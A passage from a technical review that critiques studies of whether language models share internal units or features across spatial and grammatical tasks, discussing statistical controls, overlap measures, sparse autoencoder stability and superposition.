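There is good reason to expect at least that much correlation, because Martorell's list may count the same position in several layers. If each position appeared in three neighbouring layers with nearly the same value, the 286 units would amount to about 95 distinct units, and z would fall to 1.6. Units drawn at random from neighbouring layers seldom share a position, so the random control isn't equivalent even when it matches the number of units per layer.

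Martorell could address this by shuffling the "spatial" labels among the 400 prompts and recalculating the lean many times. The activations would stay the same, so the connections between units would remain intact. If a lean of 0.19 turned up in 10% of the shuffles, the p-value would be 0.10.

### What a higher average would mean

Martorell describes units with positive correlations as more active on spatial questions, but hidden-state values can be negative, and a unit at −5 is as active as one at +5. A unit whose value drops sharply on spatial prompts distinguishes them from other prompts as well as one whose value rises, yet it counts against the hypothesis in his test. A group with half its units at an r of 0.5 and half at −0.5 would fail the test, while a group with every r close to 0.01 would pass easily.

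This matters most for the position units. Suppose a unit is high when the agent is in column 5 and low when it is in column 1. If the model also used this unit for everyday scenes, it should be high when a bookshelf is on the right and low when the bookshelf is on the left. We would not expect it to be higher for a library scene than for a prompt about burnout. Over 200 prompts with objects on both sides, the unit's correlation with the label could be close to zero even if it was the kind of shared representation Martorell was looking for. His negative result is therefore weak evidence against a shared code for position.

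The positive result has a similar problem. The correct-move units were selected because their activity differs between right and wrong moves. Every grid prompt is spatial, so a unit that only signalled "this is a spatial problem" would have stayed active throughout the game and would not have been selected. Yet the library prompts test for exactly that kind of signal. A test of whether the model reuses its judgement of moves in the library would compare the units' activity as the model gives right and wrong answers. Martorell had the model generate an answer to every prompt, but he averaged the units' activity over the input, before the model had answered.

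Signed correlations help test whether the core units are just generally responsive. If they were, they would probably also correlate strongly with the "spatial" label, but some positively and others negatively, so they would produce no overall lean. If the lean is real, it needs a different explanation.

### Words, topics and length

The most obvious candidate is vocabulary. Martorell describes his spatial prompts as having explicit cues, such as directions and relative positions, so words like "left", "right" and "behind" appear in the prompts labeled spatial by design. The library prompt has 34 words, two of which are directions. If each word is one token, a unit that reached 5 on each direction word and stayed at 0 on everything else would average 2 × 5 / 34 = 0.29 on the library prompt and 0 on the burnout prompt. Its activation would correlate positively with the label even if the unit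 didn't represent where the bookshelf is.

A unit that responded equally to all four direction words would probably not have become a core unit, because the model answers with one of those words at every step of the game, whether the move is correct or not. But a unit that responded mainly to one direction word could have become a core unit if that answer was correct more or less often than the others. "Right" poses a particular problem because it also means "correct" in English, so a unit that tracked correctness on any subject might well respond to "right" in a sentence about furniture.

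The prompts also differ in subject. The published spatial examples are about rooms, furniture and lost objects, and the non-spatial ones are about burnout and a monkey, so units that respond to indoor scenes would separate the two sets. A better control would keep the library setting but remove the layout, for example by giving the prices of the table and the bookshelf and asking which costs more. Such questions would also show whether the units respond to comparisons in general.

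Prompt length can also matter, because Martorell averaged over all the input tokens. These presumably include the instruction before every prompt, which tells the model to answer precisely and briefly. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 over the 30 tokens of the instruction and 1.0 over the tokens of any question. Its overall average would be 1.55 with a 25-token question and 1.40 with a 45-token question, even though it responds to both questions in the same way. The two published spatial examples have 34 and 43 words, while the monkey riddle has 23. These examples are too few to show that the 200 spatial prompts are longer on average, but that would be easy to check.

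Finally, a request to find a stapler has a definite answer, unlike a request to reflect on one's working habits, and it may be easier or harder for the model. If some core units track how predictable the next word is, as the previous section suggested, they would respond to any difference in how formulaic the two sets of prompts are. For example, "to your left" is easy to continue with "and to your right".

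Martorell could add prompt length to his regressions without collecting new data. But he couldn't use regression to separate the effects of direction words from those of spatial content if nearly all the spatial prompts contain direction words and almost none of the others do.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Research on reasoning in general shows how much effect a few words can have. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other researchers' methods would label "reasoning features". They compared passages of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text in six open models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two kinds of text.

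These features separated the two kinds of text well. In the three main models, the average difference was 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the configuration. In Martorell's terms, that would be a correlation with the label of about 0.32 to 0.46.

Ma and colleagues then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. In some versions, they put three words at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced other words with them. In others, they inserted short phrases, or the words with their usual context. Depending on the configuration, these changes significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

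That range includes small effects, since a rise of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to count. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest effect across all the ways of inserting words, which raises the percentages. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main models is 23% to 66%, which is still a large share of features that would otherwise pass as signs of reasoning.

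The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature detected, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a maths problem. The standard is strict, because a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could also fail.

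Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose the hidden state during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly at random over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty, λ, for each unit of activation. In their simplified version, this shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 other directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so few of them exceed 0.25. On average, the share of their combined squared size that survives is at most

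2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b) = 2.5

where φ is the bell curve's density. This comes to 1.4%, compared with 56% for the cue.

The theorem doesn't apply to Martorell's units, because they are raw entries of the hidden state and no sparsity penalty shaped them. The 45% to 90% figure doesn't apply either, because Ma and colleagues picked features for their difference between two kinds of text, whereas Martorell picked his units on the grid before looking at the prompts, which guards against choosing units that happen to fit the prompts. But his comparison has the same weakness as theirs, since even a large difference between two sets of texts can come from a few words, and the difference in his units is slight.

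The same experiment would be simple to run on the core units. One could add "left", "right" and "behind" to the burnout prompts, in sentences that describe no layout ("I left work right behind schedule"), and see whether the units become more active. One could also replace the direction words in the library prompt with clock positions, placing the table at nine o'clock and the bookshelf at three. The prompts could also be translated, and Pan and colleagues have already written spatial questions about the same household scenes in eight languages.

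### Changing the layout and keeping the words

Nobody seems to have repeated Martorell's cross-task test, with or without such controls. Pan and colleagues cite his study, but only for the finding that performance depends on format and prompting.

A stricter test would use *minimal pairs*, prompts that contain the same words but describe different layouts. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) already use part of this design in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. They generate spatial questions by rule from abstract objects ("A left of B, B above C"), which removes subject matter such as libraries and monkeys from the comparison, but not the direction words.

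Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer with pairs of drawn grids. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls. They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the size of the grid, the share of walls or the length of the shortest path. Every cell is one token, so the prompts in a pair also match in length. They found no significant difference in the model's performance between each grid and its altered version.

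They used these pairs to compare the model's behaviour, but the pairs could also be used to study its units. Reflecting Martorell's 5×5 grid from left to right moves the agent from column x to column 6 − x and leaves the number of each symbol unchanged. A unit that tracks the column should take the value it normally has for column 6 − x, while a unit that responds only to which symbols are present should keep the same value.

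For the correct-move units, the pairs have to differ only in whether the move is correct. An example prompt is "The bookshelf is on your left and the table is on your right. You want a book from the bookshelf. You turn left." Swapping the two pieces of furniture, changing the final word to "right", or doing both gives three more versions. The table shows invented activations for a unit unrelated to correctness. Its activation starts at 1, rises by 2 if the last word is "right", and rises by 0.5 if the table comes first in the prompt.

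| Layout | "You turn left" | "You turn right" |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf on the left, table on the right | 1.0 (correct) | 3.0 (wrong) |
| Table on the left, bookshelf on the right | 1.5 (wrong) | 3.5 (correct) |

The score for a unit is half the difference between the sum of the two correct versions and the sum of the two wrong ones:

D = ½ × [(1.0 + 3.5) − (3.0 + 1.5)] = 0

The effects of the final word and the order cancel out, as would those of topic and length. A unit that also rose by 1 whenever the move was correct would have a D of 1. One would record the units at the final word, which most closely matches the moment of decision in the grid game.

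This design also tests a prediction about direction, which the original test did not. D should be positive for units that rise with correct moves on the grid and negative for units that fall with them. One could reverse the sign of D for the units that fall, average over all 286 units within each scene, and test whether these averages are above zero across perhaps 200 separately written scenes. This avoids treating the units as independent, because the number of observations would be the number of scenes, and it wouldn't matter how many times the same position appears in the list.

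Even if the core units clearly passed this test, they might not be spatial. Turning away from the bookshelf one wants is odd, so a unit that tracked surprise, or whether an action suits a goal, would also pass. A non-spatial version of each scene would test for this: "Anna drinks tea and Ben drinks coffee. You want to please Anna. You bring tea." Swapping the drinks and the final word gives another four versions with the same structure. If the core units scored as high on these scenes as on the spatial ones, they would be tracking whether the action makes sense and would have little to do with space.

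## How much different spatial tasks overlap inside a model

Martorell selected units using one task and then observed their activity on another. An and colleagues instead listed the relevant sparse autoencoder features separately for each of three kinds of spatial task. The lists overlapped by only 12–18%, so An and colleagues concluded that the tasks rely on largely distinct features.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found a similar amount of overlap in grammar but drew the opposite conclusion. It compared kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb ("the dogs bark") and between determiner and noun ("these dogs"). Different kinds shared 15–23% of their units, which the paper interpreted as a sign of shared resources.

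Whether 15% is a lot depends on how much two lists would share by chance, and on how much lists for the same task share when researchers repeat the selection. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured both amounts, but An and colleagues don't report them.

### Three kinds of spatial task

An and colleagues' first family of tasks is about relations between objects. In one example, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D. The steps left and right cancel out, so E is directly behind A. In the second family, which is about orientation, the model starts out facing a direction such as north and has to give its heading after 2 to 10 turns. The third consists of movement programs, which start at the point (0, 0, 0) and move, reflect, rotate or scale it in three dimensions.

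Each family has 2,000 training questions and 200 test questions in English, with equivalent sets in Chinese and Arabic. Every question has four options, and the model must answer with a letter without first writing out its reasoning. An and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size from Alibaba. The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

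| | Relations | Orientation | Movement programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 28% | 62% |
| Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Best probe R², Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | near 0 | 0.40 |
| Best probe R², Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | near 0 | 0.39 |

Guessing would give 25%, so Qwen does better than chance on relations and movement programs but not clearly on orientation. The 62% on movement programs may reflect arithmetic more than spatial ability, as An and colleagues suggest. At least one of these questions is also flawed, because the correct answer isn't among the four options. In it, the point (2, 3, 0) is reflected "across the z-axis" and then moved up by 1. Reflection across that axis changes the signs of the other two coordinates, which gives (−2, −3, 1). The intended answer is presumably (2, 3, 1).

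Llama seems to have failed to use the answer format. A model that guessed would get about 50 of the 200 questions right, but Llama got between 0 and 8 in every family and language. An and colleagues say they took the most likely of the four letters as the model's answer. That method would have given Llama close to 25% accuracy even if it had always chosen the same letter, because they balanced the correct answers across the four positions. It seems more likely that they scored the first token Llama produced, and that this token usually wasn't a letter. Probes found about as much spatial information in Llama as in Qwen, so Llama's low accuracy is poor evidence for their view that models integrate spatial information only weakly into their answers.

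### What the probes recovered

The probes predicted the position of one object relative to another, the final heading and the final coordinates. On the movement programs, Qwen's probe had an R² of 0.40, which gives only a rough location. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 2.80 units, compared with about 3.6 for always guessing the average.

For this probe, An and colleagues' text gives an R² of about 0.25 at layer 16, while their table gives 0.402 at layer 20. They don't explain the difference, but their other figures favour the table. The error and R² are linked by

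error = spread × √(1 − R²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true coordinates. Llama's probe had an R² of 0.394 and an error of 2.79 on the same questions, which puts the spread at about 3.58. With an R² of 0.25, Qwen's error would then be 3.10. An R² of 0.402 predicts 2.77, very close to the reported 2.80.

Other entries in the table are harder to trust. The table lists layer 31 as the best layer for relations and movement programs in the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. For two of the three models, the Chinese and Arabic results on movement programs are identical to the last digit.

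An and colleagues report that R² peaked in intermediate layers and fell sharply towards the end, and they describe the spatial representations as transient. But the model only has to output a letter, so it no longer needs the coordinates once it has chosen one. One would expect R² to fall in the last layers even if the model had used its spatial information well.

On orientation, R² was near zero even in the best layer. This fits Qwen's near-chance accuracy, because a model that hasn't computed the heading can't store it. Orientation is also a poor choice for measuring overlap because the model can't do the task, and two of the three pairs of task families include it.

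### Where the 12–18% comes from

An and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the layers where the probes did best, then looked for features that respond selectively to spatial variables, such as one compass direction or a range of coordinates. These typically made up 3–5% of all the features the autoencoders found. The 12–18% figure is the overlap between the sets of features selected for different task families, but An and colleagues give no formula for it.

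The overlap percentage depends on the formula used. If two tasks each select 1,000 features and 150 are on both lists, each task shares 15% of its selected features. Another common measure, the *Jaccard index*, divides the number of shared features by the number on at least one list, which here gives 150 / 1,850, or 8%. If An and colleagues used the Jaccard index, an overlap of 12–18% would mean that equal-sized lists shared 21–31% of their features.

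It is also unclear how An and colleagues compared features across tasks. They seem to have trained nine separate autoencoders for Qwen, one for each combination of task family and language. They also chose the layer separately for each family, and Qwen's best English layers were 19 for relations, 9 for orientation and 20 for movement programs. The numbering of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so feature 500 for relations may be unrelated to feature 500 for orientation. To compare them, researchers have to match features that point in similar directions, and An and colleagues don't describe doing this. If they compared feature numbers, we could learn little from the result about what the tasks share. They plan to release their code, which should show how they made the comparison.

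The comparison between languages has the same weakness. An and colleagues found that English, Chinese and Arabic shared few of the features that most influence the answers, and inferred that the model reaches similar answers through different internal processes. But they used a separate autoencoder for each language, so some of the difference could come from the autoencoders.

### The same kind of count for grammar

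Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoided these problems by counting units of the hidden state, which are the same for every task. They used BLiMP, which contains 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, such as "these dogs bark" and "this dogs bark".

For each sentence, they recorded the absolute value of each unit's activation at the last token. They then used a t-test to compare each unit's activations on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the 1% of units with the highest scores. In Mistral-7B, one of their seven models, this gives 1,310 of 131,072 units. The table shows how many selected units two lists had in common, averaged over the models.

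| Lists compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| Two random selections | 1% |
| Two halves of a set with meaningless labels | 1.03% |
| One kind of agreement and phenomena other than agreement | 5.72–8.23% |
| Agreement and a change of words that keeps the grammar correct | 13.33% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15.26–23.17% |
| Two phenomena within one kind of agreement | 23.10–68.91% |
| Two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon | 62.99–95.45% |

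The last row shows the highest overlap to expect between two phenomena. It is below 100% because even the same method applied to the same phenomenon selects somewhat different units when the sentences change. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, which probably raises this maximum, but units chosen on BLiMP also overlapped significantly with units chosen on three other collections.

For the row with meaningless labels, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical. Units that rank highest in any comparison because their activations vary a lot would have appeared in both halves. They didn't, which is reassuring, and Martorell's core units have not had such a test. But random labels create no real difference between the two groups of sentences, so the control can't exclude units that respond to any oddity in a sentence, not just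 grammatical errors.

The word-change control, BLiMP-Lex, addresses this more directly. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that about 1,000 of the new sentences of each type were still grammatical. They then selected units that distinguished the new sentences from the originals. The 13.33% overlap between these units and the agreement units is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, and they conclude that the agreement units primarily capture grammar.

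The margin is small, though, at less than two points. The two kinds of agreement that overlap least share 15.26%. Changing a word also overlaps with agreement about twice as much as other grammatical phenomena do, so some of the shared "agreement units" may just respond to an unexpected word.

Results from other languages support their reading more strongly. In Gemma-3-4B, Google's multilingual model, the units for agreement in English overlapped with those in Russian by 9.99% and with those in Chinese by 2.22%. For subject–verb agreement, the overlap ranged from none, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages for which they had complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar grammar tended to share more units. A baseline set too low would raise the overlap for all pairs alike, so it wouldn't explain this trend, but the vocabulary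 that related languages share could. An and colleagues' three task families are too few to show a similar trend.

### Removing the units for grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether the selected units affect the model's accuracy. They selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the remaining pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed the same number of random units.

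The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points.

The gap between selected and random units also shrinks when the method changes. With the top 5% of units, accuracy fell by 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones. Replacing activations with an average value instead of zero gave drops of 7.88 and 5.82 points. This was a single average over all of a model's units, and in five of the seven models it is so close to zero that the two methods barely differ. The larger effect of the random units therefore probably comes mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma.

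These tests concern each phenomenon's own units. Showing that agreement uses shared machinery would require removing only the units that two kinds of agreement have in common, then checking that the model gets worse at both but not at other grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues leave measuring the importance of the shared units to future work.

### Chance and ceiling for the spatial tasks

If both tasks use the same dictionary of features, and the second task selects a fraction p of them at random, then on average a fraction p of the first task's features will also be selected for the second. This is the overlap expected by chance. In the grammar study, p is 1%. For An and colleagues' features, it would be 3–5%, so an overlap of 12–18% would be 2.4 to 6 times the chance level.

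Overlaps between kinds of agreement are 15 to 23 times as large as chance, which looks much more impressive. But these ratios aren't comparable, because the highest possible ratio is 1/p. That is 100 for the grammar units and only 20 to 33 for the spatial features. A better scale runs from chance to the ceiling:

position on the scale = (overlap − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

If 19% is a typical overlap between kinds of agreement, chance is 1% and the ceiling is roughly 80%, then the overlap is (19 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 0.23 of the way from chance to the ceiling. For agreement and other phenomena, with a typical overlap of 7%, the figure is 0.08. If the spatial tasks had the same ceiling, an overlap of 15% and a chance level of 4% would give (15 − 4) / (80 − 4) = 0.14.

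On those assumptions, the spatial tasks fall between the pairs that Kryvosheieva and colleagues regard as sharing units and those they regard as mostly separate. Both 0.14 and 0.23 could fairly be called "largely distinct". Kryvosheieva and colleagues can still speak of sharing because they compare agreement with other grammar and find a clear difference, but An and colleagues make no such comparison.

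The assumed 80% ceiling is the weakest part of this calculation because it comes from hidden-state units. The ceiling could be much lower for features from separately trained autoencoders.

### Features that change when the autoencoder is retrained

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing pairs to make the features' directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and its partner's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

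Other studies found higher figures, mostly with smaller dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matched features falls steadily as the dictionary grows.

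| Source | Features in the autoencoder | Share that reappear with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues (GPT-2) | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose (Pythia-160M) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose (Llama-3-8B) | about 131,000 | 30% |

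An and colleagues' autoencoders had 114,688 features each. Suppose only 30% of them had a counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same task. Two selections could then share at most about 30%, and the chance level would fall to 0.3 × 4% = 1.2%. An overlap of 15% would be (15 − 1.2) / (30 − 1.2) = 0.48 on the scale above. The spatial tasks would share about half of what a task could share with itself, so it would be hard to call them "largely distinct".

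The true ceiling could be higher or lower than 30%. An and colleagues used an older type of autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reliably reappear carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions, so the most important spatial features may be more stable than average.

However, autoencoders learn more similar features when they are trained for longer, and An and colleagues trained theirs on at most 420,000 tokens, fewer than four per feature. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for their smaller dictionary. An and colleagues also report raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps but stopping training after 300 to 400. If both figures are right, training ended before the learning rate reached half its intended value.

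Such short training would matter even more if all nine autoencoders started from the same seed. Features with the same number would start out pointing in the same direction and might not have moved far, so some of the 12–18% could reflect the starting weights rather than space. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier comparison of features between layers, in which all the autoencoders started from the same seed.

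Even a true overlap of zero between features wouldn't show that two tasks use different representations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features which fail to reappear still lie in much the same region of the hidden state each time, and that each run divides this region up differently. Suppose a model stores an object's position along three directions at right angles: left–right, front–back and up–down. One autoencoder finds exactly these. Another finds three different directions, again at right angles, each a mixture of the first three:

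(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The highest cosine similarity between directions in the two sets is about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, the overlap is therefore 0%, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space and can describe the same positions. Comparing the whole spaces would reveal the match. For two task families, one could measure how much of the variation in the first family's spatial features lies within the space spanned by the second family's features.

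### Circuits that share attention heads

Researchers have also measured overlap between *circuits*, the sets of model parts that together produce a particular behaviour. These parts are often *attention heads*, which move information between words. *MLP blocks*, the other main component of each layer, process each word's hidden state separately.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives someone a ring, and the model has to supply the name Matthew. In the other, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 attention heads (78%).

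Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the shared components in the same way on both tasks. Three heads that suppress the wrong name in the name task were active but unhelpful in the colour task. When the researchers adjusted these and one other head to behave as they do with names, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is better evidence of reuse than the count, because the adjustment changed the behaviour of later heads as expected from the circuit for names.

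As a comparison, they examined a task that asks for a plausible end year for a war. Its circuit has 18 parts and shares four of them (22%) with the colour circuit, an overlap they describe as very low. It shares 17% of its parts with the names circuit. The circuit for a task about capital cities shares 25% of its parts with the colour circuit and 25% with the names circuit. So overlaps of 17–25% count as low here, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues treat 15–23% as a sign of sharing.

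The measured overlap again depends heavily on the formula. The 32 heads in the 78% figure seem to be all the heads that either task uses, which makes it a Jaccard index. By that measure, the colour and year circuits share 4 of 42 parts, or 10%. As a share of the year circuit's 18 parts, the overlap is 22%. But nine of those 18 parts are MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out of the colour circuit. If only the year circuit's nine attention heads are counted, the overlap is 44%. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying overlap exactly is an unsolved problem.

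Overlap also varies with model size. The ten most important heads for names and the ten most important for colours shared five heads in GPT-2 Large but none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Even so, several of the heads for names in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on both tasks. A bigger model has more heads that can do the same job, so it can use a similar method for two tasks even when few of the most important heads overlap.

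The measured overlap may depend most on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six non-spatial tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two random sets, each with a tenth of a model's parts, would score about 0.05. When the parts were single neurons inside the MLP blocks, the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks.

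They then removed each task's circuit and compared the damage to that task with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. On average, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage when circuits were made of large parts, but 29.4 points more when they were made of neurons. Sparse autoencoder features, which they tested in one model, behaved much like neurons. Low overlap between features may therefore be normal for any two tasks, and An and colleagues' figure may not be specific to spatial tasks.

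Li and Subramani's results also show how much the ceiling on overlap depends on method. When they used two different techniques to find circuits for the same task, the circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. Switching techniques thus changed the list of parts more than switching tasks did. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's neuron circuit. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much more consistent units, probably in part because they ranked them by their average response to hundreds of sentences, which smooths out differences between individual examples.

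*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested attention heads in models that take both images and text for eight functions, including high-level vision and mathematical reasoning. Fewer than 7% of heads predicted any of these functions with more than 90% accuracy, and different functions tended to use partly separate sets of heads. *Attention in Space* (2026) applies a similar approach to spatial reasoning. In InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, strengthening the heads linked to spatial reasoning raised accuracy by over 10% on both spatial perception and relational reasoning. This suggests that spatial heads help with more than one kind of question, but it doesn't show that the same heads help with both.

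### Space or the answer format?

Tasks can also share parts of a model because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that its two tasks both require a yes or a no, so an overlap between them may come from weighing the evidence or only from producing the answer.

The same is true of An and colleagues' three families, which all use a template that lists four options and asks for a letter. Selecting features by how they respond to spatial variables should reduce the influence of the template, but not the influence of the direction words shared by relational questions and movement programs.

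A non-spatial task family in the same format would be a useful control. The relational questions could become questions about age, such as "B is younger than A, C is older than A. Who is oldest?" Using the same autoencoder and layer for all the families, one could compare three overlaps: between two halves of the relational questions, between relational questions and movement programs, and between relational questions and age questions. If the first were 70%, the second 15% and the third 4%, the spatial tasks would share something that the age questions don't, though not much. If the third were also 15%, the overlap between the spatial tasks would not be specific to space.

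## Whether shared units imply a shared representation

Suppose two spatial tasks shared far more units with each other than with a matched non-spatial task. It would still take an argument to get from there to an abstract model of space:

1. A set of units tracks a spatial variable in one task, such as the grid game.
2. The same units respond in another spatial task, such as the library question.
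3. So both tasks use the same representation.
4. So the model has an abstract model of space.

Martorell reasons this way about his core units, though less formally. Each claim can fail in its own way.

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The units track a spatial variable on the grid | They track something that goes with it, such as the model's confidence |
| The units respond to space in the library | They respond to words such as "left", or to rooms and furniture |
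| Both tasks use the same representation | The tasks use the same units in different ways |
| The model has an abstract model of space | What the tasks share isn't specifically spatial, or the model doesn't use it to answer |

Better controls could settle the objections about confidence and vocabulary, but the objections to the last two claims would remain even if every measurement were sound.

### Two codes in the same units

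A model with only two units could use the direction (1, 1)/√2 to store how far right the goal is on the grid, and (1, −1)/√2 to store how far right the bookshelf is in the library. A probe trained on the grid would learn to compute (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2.

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Grid probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step to the left | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Goal one step to the right | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
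| Bookshelf one step to the left | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Bookshelf one step to the right | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

Both units follow position perfectly in both tasks, so counting shared units would give an overlap of 100%. But the directions that represent position in the two tasks are at right angles, and the grid probe returns 0 wherever the bookshelf is. The tasks therefore use the same units without sharing a representation of position.

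Unit 2 is shared but changes sign, since its activation rises as the goal moves right and falls as the bookshelf moves right. If all the units have weights of equal magnitude, the cosine similarity between the directions encoding the goal's and the bookshelf's positions is the share of units that keep their sign minus the share that change it. If 143 of 286 shared units changed sign, the similarity would be 0. A list of units that passed a significance test doesn't show which ones changed sign.

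Martorell's data may contain a case like this. Hundreds of units tracked the agent's column or row in all six formats, yet probes trained on one format failed on the others, even in the last layer, where they generally scored better. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the probes used averages over the whole prompt and the unit analysis used the moment of decision.

### One code in different units

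Two tasks can also use the same direction yet appear to share almost no units. Suppose each of the 4,096 units in a layer equals 0.1x plus independent random noise, where x is the agent's position and both x and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. Each unit's correlation with x is then about 0.10. Two researchers each record 200 different examples and list the 41 units (the top 1%) most correlated with x. Their lists will probably share almost no units, because every unit tracks x equally well and the rankings depend only on sampling noise.

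With 200 examples, chance moves each measured correlation up or down by about 0.07. The units are all equally good, so chance determines which ones make the list. On average, the two lists share 0.4 units, the same as two random lists would. But the sum of all 4,096 units has a correlation of 0.99 with x in both samples, because the noise mostly cancels out.

Real models don't spread their variables this evenly. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units twice for the same grammatical phenomenon, using different sentences each time, they got mostly the same units. Still, the more evenly a model spreads a variable over its units, the less we can learn about that variable by counting top units.

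### Why a single unit may have no meaning

A model probably needs to represent many more things than it has units. It can do this through *superposition*, in which it gives features directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, it can fit three features into two units with the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that treats negative readings as zero gets the right answer. If the first two features are active together, each reads as only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. In larger models, even overlapping features interfere very little, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude.

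In the small example, all three features affect unit 1. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. If one of its features were "the goal is to the right" and another were "this passage is about furniture", the unit would be active both on the grid and in the library without representing anything common to the two. Martorell suspects that polysemantic units hold most of the model's information about the grid.

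Another, more basic reason not to expect meaning in single entries of the hidden state is that one could, in principle, rotate all of LLaMA-3.1-8B's hidden states and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing any of the model's answers. Each unit would become a mixture of the old units, and the list of core units would be different. By contrast, the network applies a non-linear function separately to each of the neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, so rotating them would change the output. This makes them better candidates for natural parts of the model.

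This argument shows that single units need not mean anything, but some may. Zeroing the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected for a grammatical phenomenon hurt performance more than zeroing random ones. They also found a unit in Gemma that was in the top 1% for 52 of their 67 phenomena. By chance, a unit would be in the top 1% for fewer than one phenomenon on average. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67.

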